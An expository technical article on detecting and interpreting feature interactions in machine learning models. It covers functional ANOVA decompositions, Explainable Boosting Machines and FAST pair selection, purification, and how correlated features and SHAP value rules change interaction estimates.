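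Because the terms add up to the model's prediction, an analyst can also delete some of them. Hiabu and colleagues simulated salaries for men who worked 40 hours a week on average and women who worked 30. Each weekly hour added one unit of salary, and being a man added 20. The model's median prediction was 29.79 units higher for men. Retraining the model without sex as a feature left this gap unchanged, because hours predicted sex. Deleting every term that contained sex reduced the gap to 10.57, close to the ten units due to the difference in hours. The method assumes that sex affects hours and salary in the way the simulation specified, but in real data the causes are usually unknown.

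### Functional ANOVA for dependent features

When features are correlated, the marginal rule can produce interaction terms that don't average to zero over the data. For the earlier function $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, with a correlation of 0.3, the rule gives a pair term of $2x_1x_2 + 0.6$. This term averages 1.2, so it raises the average prediction. Functional ANOVA avoids this because its orthogonality condition makes every interaction average to zero over the data. But the inclusion-exclusion formula doesn't work for functional ANOVA when features depend on each other, and for a long time nobody had a practical way to compute the decomposition from a data sample.

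*Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) solved this for trees. Its algorithm cuts each feature's range at the tree's split points to form a grid, and gives each term a constant value in each cell. It then uses least squares to find the values that best reproduce the tree's predictions and satisfy the orthogonality conditions. Like the marginal rule, it handles each tree separately and adds up the results.

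Bénard tested the algorithm on XGBoost models for nine datasets, using only main effects and pairs. These terms missed between 0.1% of the variance and, for bike rentals, 3%. In the California housing data, the main effect of longitude had a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area, which TreeSHAP's main effect barely showed. TreeSHAP's main effects and interactions were also often strongly correlated, so a reader could easily mistake part of one for the other.

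Two papers from 2026 extend functional ANOVA beyond trees. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit solution for any model whose features are all categorical. It builds each term from functions that equal 1, −1 or 0 divided by the probability of the combination of categories. Averaging over the data multiplies by that probability, which cancels the divisor, so the ones and minus ones sum to zero. The functions therefore have the required orthogonality however strongly the features depend on each other, which leaves only a system of linear equations to solve.

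This makes it possible to compute every term exactly, up to the highest order, if the number of combinations is moderate. The full calculation took half a second for a random forest that rates cars, with 1,728 combinations, and 54 seconds for a neural network with 12,960. Ferrere and colleagues put the practical limit at around 10,000 combinations. Beyond that, their algorithm adds terms, starting with the simplest, until it reaches a set budget. For a random forest trained on Connect-4 positions, it found the main effects in ten seconds, but they explained only 45% of the variance.

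An exact method still cannot detect an interaction between two yes/no features if the data lack one of the four combinations, as in the ultrasound example. A constant and two main effects can match the values for the other three combinations, so the algorithm, which tries simpler terms first, will report no interaction. Ferrere and colleagues point out that any additive decomposition has this problem when combinations are missing.

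In their other paper, *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) handle continuous features by replacing the ones and minus ones with polynomials and dividing by the density of the data. They prove that every model has a unique expansion in these functions, provided the data leave no region of the feature space empty. The analyst can then find the terms by regression on the model's predictions, without knowing how the model works inside. The same procedure can decompose a tree ensemble and a neural network, which makes the two easier to compare.

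The theory is exact, but the analyst has to estimate the densities and limit the polynomial degree. With main effects and pairs, the method reproduced 92% of the variance of an XGBoost model of bike rentals. The other 8% may come partly from the polynomials rather than from higher-order interactions, because smooth polynomials cannot exactly follow the steps in a tree's predictions. Bénard's method, which is specialised for trees, missed only 3% of the variance for another XGBoost model of the same data, so it still looks like the better choice for these models.

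### Too many terms to plot

An XGBoost model with eight features and the default depth of 6 can have 246 terms besides the constant. Only 36 of them involve one or two features and can be shown in an ordinary plot. Each additional feature on a path also makes computation harder by doubling the number of subsets at its leaf, and FastPD has to store a list of rows for each subset.

Liu and colleagues therefore suggest keeping only the main effects and pairwise interactions, and reporting how far their sum differs from the original model on average. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026) gives a fuller version of this check for a different kind of boosted model, reporting the shares of variance due to main effects, pairwise interactions and higher-order interactions.

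A small remainder is good evidence that the explanation fits the model overall, but weaker evidence that it fits any individual prediction. If a three-way interaction shifts 1% of the predictions by a full standard deviation, it adds only about 1% to the variance. An analyst who drops it would lose little on average but would badly misexplain those predictions.

The surest way to get a short list of effects is to limit the depth of the trees before training. SelfExplainML's *XGBoost Depth 2* describes a tool that trains XGBoost with trees of depth 2 and then rewrites the model exactly as main effects and pairwise interactions.

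## Models built so that each interaction is a visible term

An analyst can rewrite a depth-2 XGBoost model exactly as a sum of main effects and pairwise interactions. Some researchers think that important models should have this form from the start. If a model is a short sum of functions of one or two features, anyone can plot each function and see the whole model, without having to infer interactions from the vertical spread of a dependence plot.

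### The argument for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the best-known advocate of this view, argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards, because an explanation that differs from the model will sometimes be wrong about it.

In *Explanation & Interpretability*, Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research recommends SHAP and similar methods to people who have no access to the training data, who receive a finished model, or who must use a particular kind of black box. He advises people who train their own models to choose an interpretable one, because its explanations are exact and they can correct its mistakes by hand. Exactness is a weaker reason to avoid tree ensembles than to avoid neural networks, since the methods in the last two sections can also explain trees exactly, given a value function, though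 they don't make an ensemble as easy to correct.

Caruana's main example is a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. Using it to send these patients home would have been dangerous. The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned.

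In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted a readable model to the same data, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 features. This model also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, but the asthma effect was one of 56 terms, each with its own plot. A doctor could set that term to zero or redraw it.

The asthma effect is a main effect, and a SHAP dependence plot of a boosted model would probably have shown it too, but the doctor could not have edited the model through that plot. Interactions make editing harder, because changing the main effect of asthma leaves any pair term with asthma unchanged. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* comes with a similar warning about a function that forces a feature's effect to only rise or only fall. The function adjusts only one term, so the analyst must also leave out every pair that contains the feature.

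Hu, Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo (2023) make the statisticians' case for these models in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*. They point out that most practitioners already know main effects and interactions from linear models, and that statisticians studied sums of such terms long before machine learning rediscovered them. They also argue that main effects and pairs capture most of the structure in many tabular datasets, but acknowledge that the plots may not look like the formula that generated the data. For example, if the true function is $|x_1|\,x_2$ and the features are independent with mean zero, the plots show a straight-line main effect for $x_2$ and a pair term that corrects it.

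### How an Explainable Boosting Machine learns

A generalized additive model, or GAM, is a sum of one-feature functions. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, added selected pairs and called the result a GA2M:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k) \in P} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k).$$

Here $P$ is the list of selected pairs, and $g$ sets the scale on which the terms add up, such as log-odds for a yes/no outcome. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a GA2M that learns its functions by boosting small trees. It is part of InterpretML, an open-source library that began at Microsoft.

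Training starts by sorting each continuous feature's values into bins. InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* lists default limits of 1,024 bins for main effects and 64 per feature for pairs. A main effect is then a table with one number per bin, and a pair term is a grid of at most about 4,000 cells.

The algorithm next learns the main effects. It fits a two-leaf tree to the model's current errors, splitting only on age, and adds a small fraction of that tree (1.5% for classification, 4% for regression) to the table for age. It does the same for each of the other features in turn, then repeats the cycle. The steps are so small that the order of the features hardly matters, and correlated features share the credit. Thousands of trees may contribute to the table for age, but their sum still depends only on age.

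InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* describes this round-robin procedure, but the library has not used it by default since February 2024. In the GitHub discussion *Some hyperparameter questions*, a developer explains that strict rotation overfitted some features and underfitted others. The library now spends most of its steps on whichever feature has the largest estimated improvement. It still visits every feature regularly, but by default only to update those estimates. The new procedure can change the shape of the curves, but each tree in this stage still uses a single feature.

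When the error on held-out data stops falling, the algorithm freezes the main effects and calculates the residuals, the errors that remain. A method called FAST then ranks all pairs of features by how well a very simple model of the two features predicts these residuals. The analyst chooses how many of the top pairs to keep, or accepts the default.

The algorithm holds the main effects fixed and boosts the chosen pairs on the residuals, much as it boosted the single features. Each tree cuts one feature of the pair once, then cuts the other feature separately on each side.

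By default, the library trains a model on each of 14 random samples of the data and averages the resulting tables. The averaging smooths the curves, and the library uses the differences between the 14 versions to draw error bars on each plot.

### FAST on one pair

FAST places one cut on each feature, which divides the cases into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each. It tries every combination of cuts and keeps the one that reduces the sum of squared residuals the most. If quadrant $r$ has $n_r$ cases whose residuals add up to $S_r$, the reduction is

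$$\sum_{r=1}^{4} \frac{S_r^2}{n_r}.$$

Suppose we have 90 people, ten for each combination of three age groups and three levels of blood pressure. After the model has learned the main effects, the average residuals are:

| | Low pressure | Medium pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| 45 to 64 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 65 and over | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Each row and column adds up to zero, because the main effects have already absorbed everything that depends on age or blood pressure alone. What remains is an interaction in which high blood pressure matters more for younger people. One possible choice is to cut age at 45 and separate high blood pressure from the rest:

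| Quadrant | Cases | Sum of residuals | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45, pressure not high | 20 | −40 | 80 |
| Under 45, high pressure | 10 | 40 | 160 |
| 45 and over, pressure not high | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 45 and over, high pressure | 20 | −40 | 80 |

The total reduction is 360. The other three combinations of cuts give smaller reductions of 90, 90 and 22.5, so the pair's score is the 360. FAST compares this score with those of all the other pairs.

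The method is fast because it keeps running totals instead of going back to the data for each new cut. It looks up the sum for one quadrant from these totals and finds the other three by subtraction. In the example, the first quadrant has a sum of −40 and the total for everyone under 45 is zero, so the second quadrant must have a sum of 40. The column totals give the last two in the same way.

Lou and colleagues tested FAST on simulated data with ten features and 10,000 cases, where it ranked all 45 feature pairs in less than a second. Grove, a method that compares models trained with and without each interaction, took almost a week. Lou and colleagues also tried to find interactions by counting how often two features appeared on the same path in a tree ensemble. The counts did not match the true interactions well, which is unsurprising because features can share a path without interacting.

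### Reading one prediction

To make a prediction, an EBM looks up one number in each table and adds these numbers to a baseline. For a yes/no outcome, it then converts the total from log-odds to a probability.

In the pneumonia data, 10.86% of patients died, which corresponds to a baseline log-odds of about −2.1. Being under 50 contributes −0.27, and being 86 contributes about 0.35. If a patient's other terms sum to zero, the predicted risk is 8.5% for someone under 50 and 15% for an 86-year-old. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, which would raise the older patient's risk to 32% or more.

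A pair term adds one more number, which the reader finds on a heat map. SHAP would split this number between the two features. Caruana and colleagues found an interaction between age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, the pair term was highest for the youngest adults and fell with age, but among those without cancer it rose with age. They suggest that cancers from childhood differ from those that develop later. To get the whole effect of age for someone with cancer, the reader has to add the main effect of age to the number on the heat map.

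### A missing pair and a small interaction value

The pneumonia model includes only ten of the 1,035 possible pairs. If age and heart rate are not among the selected pairs, heart rate has the same effect on the log-odds at every age. This holds for every possible patient, including those unlike anyone in the data, so there is no need to estimate or check it.

A SHAP interaction value of zero is much weaker evidence about a model, because it describes only one prediction. In the earlier model that computes $x_1x_2$, the pair value is zero whenever $x_1 = 0$. In a deeper ensemble, a pair value also includes shares of larger interactions, which can cancel the pair's own effect. Even if the value is close to zero for everyone in a dataset, it may be large for a patient outside it.

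Neither result shows that two features do not interact in the world. An EBM may lack a term for a pair because the features have separate effects, or because FAST ranked the pair 11th and the analyst kept only the top ten. As with an ensemble of stumps, features without a shared term can still interact on the probability scale.

### Other models with restricted interactions

GAMI-Tree is an alternative to the EBM that also uses only main effects and pairwise interactions. In *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2022) built it from trees that fit a line in each leaf instead of a constant. Lines follow a smooth trend with fewer splits than constants do, so the resulting curves are less jagged.

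For each pair, GAMI-Tree's filter splits on one feature and fits a line with a few bends to the other, then swaps them and keeps the better result. This takes more computation than placing two cuts but can detect more complicated patterns. By default, GAMI-Tree chooses ten pairs, fits them, refits the main effects, and repeats this process up to five times, so a pair that the filter misses in one round can enter in a later one. Finally, a purification step moves any main effects contained in the pair terms into the main-effect terms.

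GAMI-Tree also boosts only the feature that helps most at each step, so a useless feature may never enter the model. By contrast, an EBM includes a main-effect term for every feature, as Greenwell points out in *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*.

A random planted forest fits main effects and interactions together, but in separate trees. If an ordinary tree splits on fever and then splits the fever branch on cough, the second split replaces the fever leaf with two leaves that depend on both symptoms. The algorithm in *Random Planted Forest* (2020) instead keeps the fever leaf in a tree for fever alone and puts the two new leaves in a separate tree for the pair. Each split, in either tree, corrects the current residuals. The forest averages many such collections of trees, and an analyst can read each term from the trees for its features. The analyst also sets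 the maximum number of features in an interaction.

Boosting with trees of depth 2 needs no new algorithm. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) proposes training shallow ensembles and converting them to a functional ANOVA decomposition. The conversion is faithful to the trained model, but an optional next step that removes trivial terms changes it slightly. This approach combines the second and third positions in the debate, since the analyst restricts the model before training and extracts the terms afterwards.

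A depth limit restricts the order of the interactions but not their number. A tree that splits on age and then on cancer in one branch and heart rate in the other contains two pairs. An ensemble of 1,000 such trees can contain up to 2,000, enough to cover all 1,035 pairs in the pneumonia data.

Interaction constraints forbid particular combinations of features. In the boosting libraries XGBoost and LightGBM, the analyst can list groups of features that may appear on the same path through a tree. If age and cancer form one group and every other feature has a group to itself, only age and cancer can interact. A group of five features, however, can still produce a five-way interaction if the trees are deep enough. The constraints do not search for interactions, so they are most useful when the analyst already knows which ones to allow. They also do not make the remaining interactions visible,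 so the analyst still has to extract and plot the terms.

| Model | Highest order | Interactions that can exist |
|---|---|---|
| EBM with automatic selection | 2 | The pairs that FAST selects |
| EBM with terms specified by the analyst | Set by the analyst | The listed terms |
| GAMI-Tree | 2 | The pairs that its filter selects |
| Random planted forest | Set by the analyst | Any group up to that size |
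| Boosting with depth-2 trees | 2 | Any pair |
| Boosting with separate groups of allowed features | The tree depth or the size of the largest group, whichever is smaller | Any combination within a group |

### Pairs that FAST can miss

An EBM is guaranteed to contain only the selected pairs, but those may not be the right ones. Caruana himself describes FAST as a heuristic. Lou and colleagues first outlined a more careful procedure that would fit a full model for every pair, add the best pair, refit everything and repeat. This required too much computation for large datasets, so they ranked the pairs once with the simple four-quadrant model.

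One cut per feature is enough for the blood pressure example but not for every interaction. In a hypothetical bike rental dataset, each day is divided into four equal periods (night, morning rush, midday and evening rush). Working days have 30 more rentals than the main effects predict in each rush period and 30 fewer in each of the other two, and days off show the reverse. If each combination has the same number of cases, the best single cut on the time of day captures only a third of this interaction, and a cut between the morning rush and midday captures none of it.

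If the pair still ranks high enough, this does little harm, because the EBM will then boost many trees with different cuts, and together they can learn the whole pattern. But if weaker interactions with simpler shapes take all the places, the model will leave this one out. GAMI-Tree's filter is less exposed to the problem because it can make several cuts on the time of day.

Noise can also change the ranking. In Lou and colleagues' simulated example, FAST ranked ten of the 11 true pairs in the top ten places but put the last one below a false pair. Correlated features create more false candidates.

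The analyst can reduce these risks by keeping more pairs than necessary and then dropping the least important, as InterpretML suggests. The analyst can also specify pairs directly, which makes sense when there is a medical or scientific reason to expect an interaction. Both options still require judgement, but others can at least see and question the list of pairs in an EBM.

### Interactions among three features

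A GA2M cannot represent a three-way interaction, however strong it is. In the earlier example of the product $x_1x_2x_3$, no single feature or pair predicts anything about the output. With enough data, the main effects would be flat, FAST would find no pair worth adding, and the EBM would predict zero for everyone, so its plots would perfectly describe a model with no predictive value.

A deeper ensemble could learn this function if its trees made the right splits, but these are difficult to find because the first split on any feature brings no improvement. Ordinary SHAP plots of an ensemble that did learn it would show vertical spread, so the analyst could at least see that the features interact.

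In practice, the loss is usually less extreme. In the bike rental model that Hiabu and colleagues decomposed, hour and temperature interacted more strongly on days off. A GA2M has only one grid for hour and temperature, so the grid would have to be a compromise between working days and days off. A reader couldn't tell from the grid that it described neither kind of day accurately.

Defenders of GA2Ms reply that restricting the model to terms of one or two features can help. Lou and colleagues suggest that a dataset may be too small to estimate more complicated functions well, so a model without them gains more from lower variance than it loses in flexibility. This would explain why their GA2Ms came close to random forests in accuracy on most of their datasets.

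Users can also add three-way terms to an EBM. InterpretML has supported them since version 0.3.0 in November 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*, a copy of the project's release notes. InterpretML automatically selects only pairs, so users must specify larger groups themselves. Its *Custom Interactions* shows how to do this for a model that predicts income from 14 features. The example fits main effects and then ten pairs, ranks all the triples on the remaining error, and adds the top ten. It describes three-way terms as typically unnecessary, and here they improved the predictions only slightly.

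These terms are harder to read. The library still reports their exact contribution to each prediction, but it does not plot them for the model as a whole. An analyst could plot them by hand if one of the features has few values, as working day does, but this is difficult when all three features are continuous.

### Hundreds of terms

The pneumonia model had only ten pairs because Caruana and colleagues chose the number by cross-validation, which tests models on data held out from training. Recent default settings include many more pairs. InterpretML began to include ten pairs automatically in January 2021. A default EBM that Greenwell later trained on 85 features to predict who would buy caravan insurance had 77 pairs and 162 terms in total.

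The library raised the default again in June 2025. Its documentation now gives three pairs per feature for classification and five for regression. At three pairs per feature, Greenwell's model would have 340 terms, 255 of them pairs, and the pneumonia model would have 138 pairs instead of ten. Greenwell warns that an EBM with hundreds of terms becomes much less transparent. Each plot would still be exact, but few people would study 340 of them. A reader interested in one feature would have to combine its main effect with every pair that includes it.

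According to InterpretML's documentation, regression models tend to predict best with 25 to 50 interaction pairs per feature, but this would usually be too many to interpret. In a regression model with 46 features, that many would mean including every possible pair. Even among EBMs, the analyst therefore has to choose between a readable model and a slightly more accurate one.

Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by importance, since a few usually matter much more than the rest. Sorting works especially well for a single patient, because each term contributes one number to the patient's score. They also adjust each term to average zero over the training data, so an analyst can delete an unimportant term without changing the average score.

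They tried this on a model that predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 features and 4,456 terms. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the six largest contributions all came from drugs, and together they suggested aggressive chemotherapy for a cancer that was not responding well. This summary is useful to a doctor but leaves out most of the calculation. The baseline rate of 8.9% corresponds to −2.3 in log-odds and the patient's prediction to 2.5, a difference of about 4.9. The six terms add up to 1.5, so the other 4,450 contributed more than two thirds of the increase.

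## Correlated features and the meaning of an interaction

SHAP interaction values, functional decompositions and EBM plots all describe a trained model. Many readers also want to know whether the features interact in the data, but the data may not be enough to determine this when the features are strongly correlated.

### Two features that are almost the same

Suppose a nurse takes each patient's blood pressure twice, a minute apart. The readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. If very low and very high pressure both raise the risk, $x_1^2$ may fit the data well. The product $x_1x_2$ will fit about equally well, because the two readings are nearly equal for almost everyone. If the readings are normally distributed, the square and the product have a correlation of 0.995, even though the square is a main effect and the product is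 an interaction.

The additive function $\frac12(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ approximates the product even more closely. It exceeds the product by $\frac12(x_1 - x_2)^2$, which is tiny when the readings agree. The variance of this difference is only 0.01% of the product's variance. An analyst whose model includes both squared terms would need about 5,000 times as many patients to detect the interaction as they would if the readings were uncorrelated.

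The candidate formulas give clearly different values only for patients whose readings are far apart. For readings of 2 and −2, for example, the square of the first is 4 and the product is −4. The dataset will contain no such patient, because a gap of 4 is 28 times the standard deviation of the difference between readings.

The same problem occurs in regression. Rdz-Navarro and Yang-Wallentin (2020), in *Specification issues in nonlinear SEM*, explain that interactions and quadratic effects become more alike when predictors are correlated, so a model with interaction terms but no quadratic terms can show an interaction when the true effect is quadratic. According to *Should Moderated Regressions Include or Exclude Quadratic Terms?* (2024), adding the quadratic terms solves this if the usual regression assumptions hold.

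A tree ensemble has no squared term, so it fits a U-shaped curve with splits. A tree might first separate readings below −1 and then, among the rest, readings above 1. Noise can determine whether each split uses $x_1$ or $x_2$. If both splits use $x_1$, the tree has no interaction, but if one uses $x_1$ and the other $x_2$, it does. An EBM would almost certainly describe the curve with main effects, because it learns those before any pairs. That description is simpler, but it results from the order of training and is not evidence against an interaction.

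### Three rules for unknown features

Correlation also affects Shapley explanations of a model whose formula we know exactly, because they depend on how the value function treats unknown features. The interventional rule averages over the whole reference dataset, and TreeSHAP's path-dependent rule weights a tree's branches by their shares of the training data. The observational (or conditional) rule averages only over cases that share the known values.

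We can compare them on the additive tree in which fever adds 20 and cough adds 10. Half of the patients have a fever, and 80% of them also cough, compared with 20% of patients without a fever.

Suppose we know only that a patient has a cough. The interventional rule uses the overall fever rate of 50%, so it predicts $10 + 0.5 \times 20 = 20$. The observational rule uses the 80% fever rate among patients who cough, so it predicts $10 + 0.8 \times 20 = 26$. The path-dependent rule predicts 20 if the tree splits on fever first, because it then weights the fever branches by the overall rate. It predicts 26 if the tree splits on cough first, because it then weights them by the rate among patients who cough.

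| What we know about a patient with both symptoms | Interventional | Observational | Path-dependent, fever first | Path-dependent, cough first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Fever only | 25 | 28 | 28 | 25 |
| Cough only | 20 | 26 | 20 | 26 |
| Both | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Interaction | 0 | −9 | −3 | −6 |

The tree just adds two effects, and only the interventional rule gives an interaction of zero. The observational value of −9 reflects redundancy in the data, because knowing about one symptom makes the other less surprising.

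A reader could still discover that the tree is additive from the observational values for all four kinds of patients, but not from one patient's explanation. The values are −9 for both symptoms, 3 for fever only, −3 for cough only and 9 for neither, so the four-corner formula gives $-9 - 3 + 3 + 9 = 0$. With more features, even this check can fail. If a third feature tends to be high only when fever and cough occur together, a model that uses only that feature can show an observational interaction between fever and cough.

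### Predictions outside the data

The interventional rule describes the additive tree correctly, but to do so it combines feature values that may never occur together. For example, suppose the two blood pressure readings are identical and a patient has a reading of 2 on both. One model computes $x_1^2$ and the other computes $x_1x_2$.

| Rule | Model | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ | Interaction |
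|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | $x_1^2$ | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Interventional | $x_1x_2$ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Observational | Either | 1.5 | 1.5 | −3 |

The models give the same prediction for every real patient, yet their interventional interactions are 0 and 5. The difference comes entirely from pairs of readings such as 2 and −1, which no patient has.

Hiabu and colleagues point out more generally that two models that agree wherever there are data can have different SHAP values. Other researchers have used this to hide a model's reliance on protected features. Hiabu and colleagues conclude that when features are correlated, an explanation must list every interaction to be meaningful. A full list shows how a particular model works, but their decomposition averages over the same impossible patients, so it can't tell us whether $x_1^2$ or $x_1x_2$ is the better account of blood pressure.

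*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a dispute over the interventional rule. Aas, Jullum and Løland rejected its use in risk management because predictions for unrealistic cases can give highly correlated features implausibly large values.

### Credit for features the model does not use

The observational rule avoids impossible patients and gives the same explanation for both blood pressure models. The drawback is that $x_2$ gets half the credit even in the model that doesn't use it.

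Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) object to this in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* with an even simpler case. Their model returns $x_1$, and the data contain a second yes/no feature, $x_2$, that always equals $x_1$. When both are 1, the observational rule gives $x_2$ a SHAP value of 0.25 and implies an interaction of −0.5 between the two features, even though the model uses only $x_1$.

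The case for the interventional rule rests on a distinction between a patient's real blood pressure and the number entered into the model. Changing the number does not change the patient or any other input. The interventional rule measures how that change affects the output, so it requires no knowledge of what causes what in the body.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right rule depends on the question. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Under the observational rule, body mass index received credit even though it was not an input to the model, because it is correlated with the other features. This can be useful if a lender removes a sensitive feature, because the observational rule may reveal that the model can reconstruct it from others.

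They also tested both rules on practical tasks. In a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. This is expected because in a linear model, a feature's interventional value equals how far the prediction moves when the feature returns to its average.

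For the other task, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a linear model that tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also credited relevant genes that the model had dropped. Neither test involved interactions, but the distinction should apply to them too. A programmer debugging a model wants to know which inputs it combines, while a biologist choosing genes for an experiment cares less about how one particular model combines them.

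### When the layout of the trees changes the answer

The path-dependent rule gave interactions of −3 and −6 for trees that make identical predictions. The SHAP values differ even more. When the tree tests fever first, fever gets 11.5 and cough gets 3.5. When it tests cough first, fever gets 7 and cough gets 8, so the symptom that ranks as more important depends on which one the tree tests first.

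In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues constructed a similar example to show that this could happen in ordinary training. Their two trees compute the same function but split first on different features. Those first splits are almost equally good by the usual criteria, so a small change in the data could determine which tree the algorithm builds. For 27% of the data, TreeSHAP's path-dependent values rank the two features in opposite orders for the two trees.

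Filom and colleagues also show that path-dependent values generally don't approach either the interventional or the observational values as the dataset grows. A feature that no tree uses gets zero path-dependent credit, but a feature can get credit for a split that doesn't change the output. In a large ensemble, some of these errors may average out because the trees have different layouts, but this isn't guaranteed.

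Since version 0.47 of the SHAP library, the tree explainer has defaulted to "auto", which uses the path-dependent rule when the user passes in only a model. For the interventional rule, the documentation recommends supplying 100 to 1,000 random rows of background data.

Users who want interaction values may have to use the path-dependent rule, even though its interactions are the hardest to interpret. According to Seldon's *TreeSHAP*, the documentation for another explanation library built on SHAP, that library can compute interaction values only with this rule.

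### Main effects hidden in a pair term

Models with visible terms don't need a rule for unknown features, but they have a related problem. Suppose a model contains only the pair term $x_1x_2$, and the features have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. We can rewrite it as

$$x_1x_2 = \mu_1\mu_2 + \mu_2(x_1 - \mu_1) + \mu_1(x_2 - \mu_2) + (x_1 - \mu_1)(x_2 - \mu_2).$$

The two middle terms are main effects. If the features are independent with mean 3 and variance 1, the main effects account for 18/19 of the variance. A heat map of $x_1x_2$ would look like a strong interaction, although the interaction accounts for only about 5% of the variance.

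Purification moves such main effects out of the pair terms. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm for any model made of tables, including tree ensembles and EBMs. The algorithm subtracts the average of each row of a pair table from that row and adds it to the matching main effect, then does the same for the columns. It repeats this until every row and column averages zero. Finally, it moves the average of each main effect into the constant. The predictions don't change, because the algorithm adds to one term whatever it subtracts from another.

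The fever-and-cough tree can be stored as a single pair table with 80 for both symptoms and 0 elsewhere. If all four cells have equal weight, the fever row averages 40, and subtracting that average leaves 40 and −40. The other row stays at zero. The columns now average 20 and −20, and subtracting these leaves 20 for patients with both symptoms or neither, and −20 for patients with only one.

The averages require weights, and the weights affect the answer. Lengerich and colleagues compare equal weights for all cells, weights based on the number of training cases in each cell, and a mixture of the two. If the symptoms are correlated as in the additive example, the fever-and-cough tree's prediction of 80 for a patient with both symptoms breaks down as follows:

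| Method | Constant | Fever | Cough | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purification with equal weights | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Purification with data weights | 32 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Interventional rule | 32 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Observational rule | 32 | 32 | 32 | −16 |

The pair's contribution ranges from −16 to 32 depending on the method, so even its sign can change, although the four-corner formula gives 80 every time.

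The weights matter in real models too. Lengerich and colleagues trained XGBoost with depth-2 trees on the California housing data. Before purification, the heat map for latitude and longitude showed the highest home prices in the Pacific Ocean, because it also contained main effects from Los Angeles and San Francisco. Purification removed this pattern. In a model of the COMPAS risk score, which US courts have used in bail decisions, the strength of the main effects varied considerably with the weights.

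EBMs need less purification because they learn main effects before pairs, but purification can still change their main effects. In a GA2M that predicted deaths in intensive care, it noticeably changed the main effect of blood urea nitrogen, and the shape of the curve near a level of 50 depended on the weights used. Lengerich and colleagues consider the data's true distribution the correct weighting but acknowledge that analysts seldom know it.

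Even perfect knowledge of the distribution would not make the interaction a property of the model alone. If the blood pressure readings follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$ and the model computes $x_1x_2$, the purified interaction accounts for this share of its variance:

$$\left(\frac{1 - \rho^2}{1 + \rho^2}\right)^2.$$

For the same model, the share is 100% when the readings are uncorrelated, 36% when their correlation is 0.5, and 0.01% when it is 0.99. Under the interventional rule, by contrast, the pair term is $x_1x_2 + \rho$, which is the whole product plus a constant at every correlation.

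If the readings were identical, purification would have no unique answer, because $x_1^2$, $x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$ would be equal at every data point. The uniqueness proof by Ferrere and colleagues does not cover this case, since most combinations of readings would never occur.

### Accurate models that disagree

If several accounts fit the data, accurate models may learn different ones. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often this happens across 24 datasets and five models: XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, a random forest and a logistic regression. Thackshanaramana trained each model three times per dataset with default settings and kept the test cases where all five predicted the same class, about 68% on average.

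For each of these cases, Thackshanaramana ranked the features by SHAP value in each model and calculated the rank correlation between every pair of models. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. Over 93,510 comparisons, the correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree ensembles and 0.415 between a tree ensemble and logistic regression. It was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons.

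Among 200 people for whom XGBoost and logistic regression predicted the same income class, the two models' top three features differed in 99.5% of cases. XGBoost mostly relied on marital status, family relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. Several of these features overlap. The value "husband", for example, reveals both sex and marital status, so a model can get much of the same information from different columns.

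Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions, which trees can learn and logistic regression cannot, and offers a proof that the gap persists with unlimited data if the true relationship contains an interaction. But the proof wrongly treats trees and linear models as equivalent when there are no interactions. A tree ensemble can learn a curved main effect, while a linear model fits a straight line. Comparing the ensembles with an EBM without pair terms would have helped separate the effect of curves from that of interactions, but the study included no EBM.

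A second experiment used the same training data for both models in each pair. Two XGBoost models with different random seeds agreed perfectly, while XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369. XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the two XGBoost models were probably identical, which makes their perfect agreement weak evidence.
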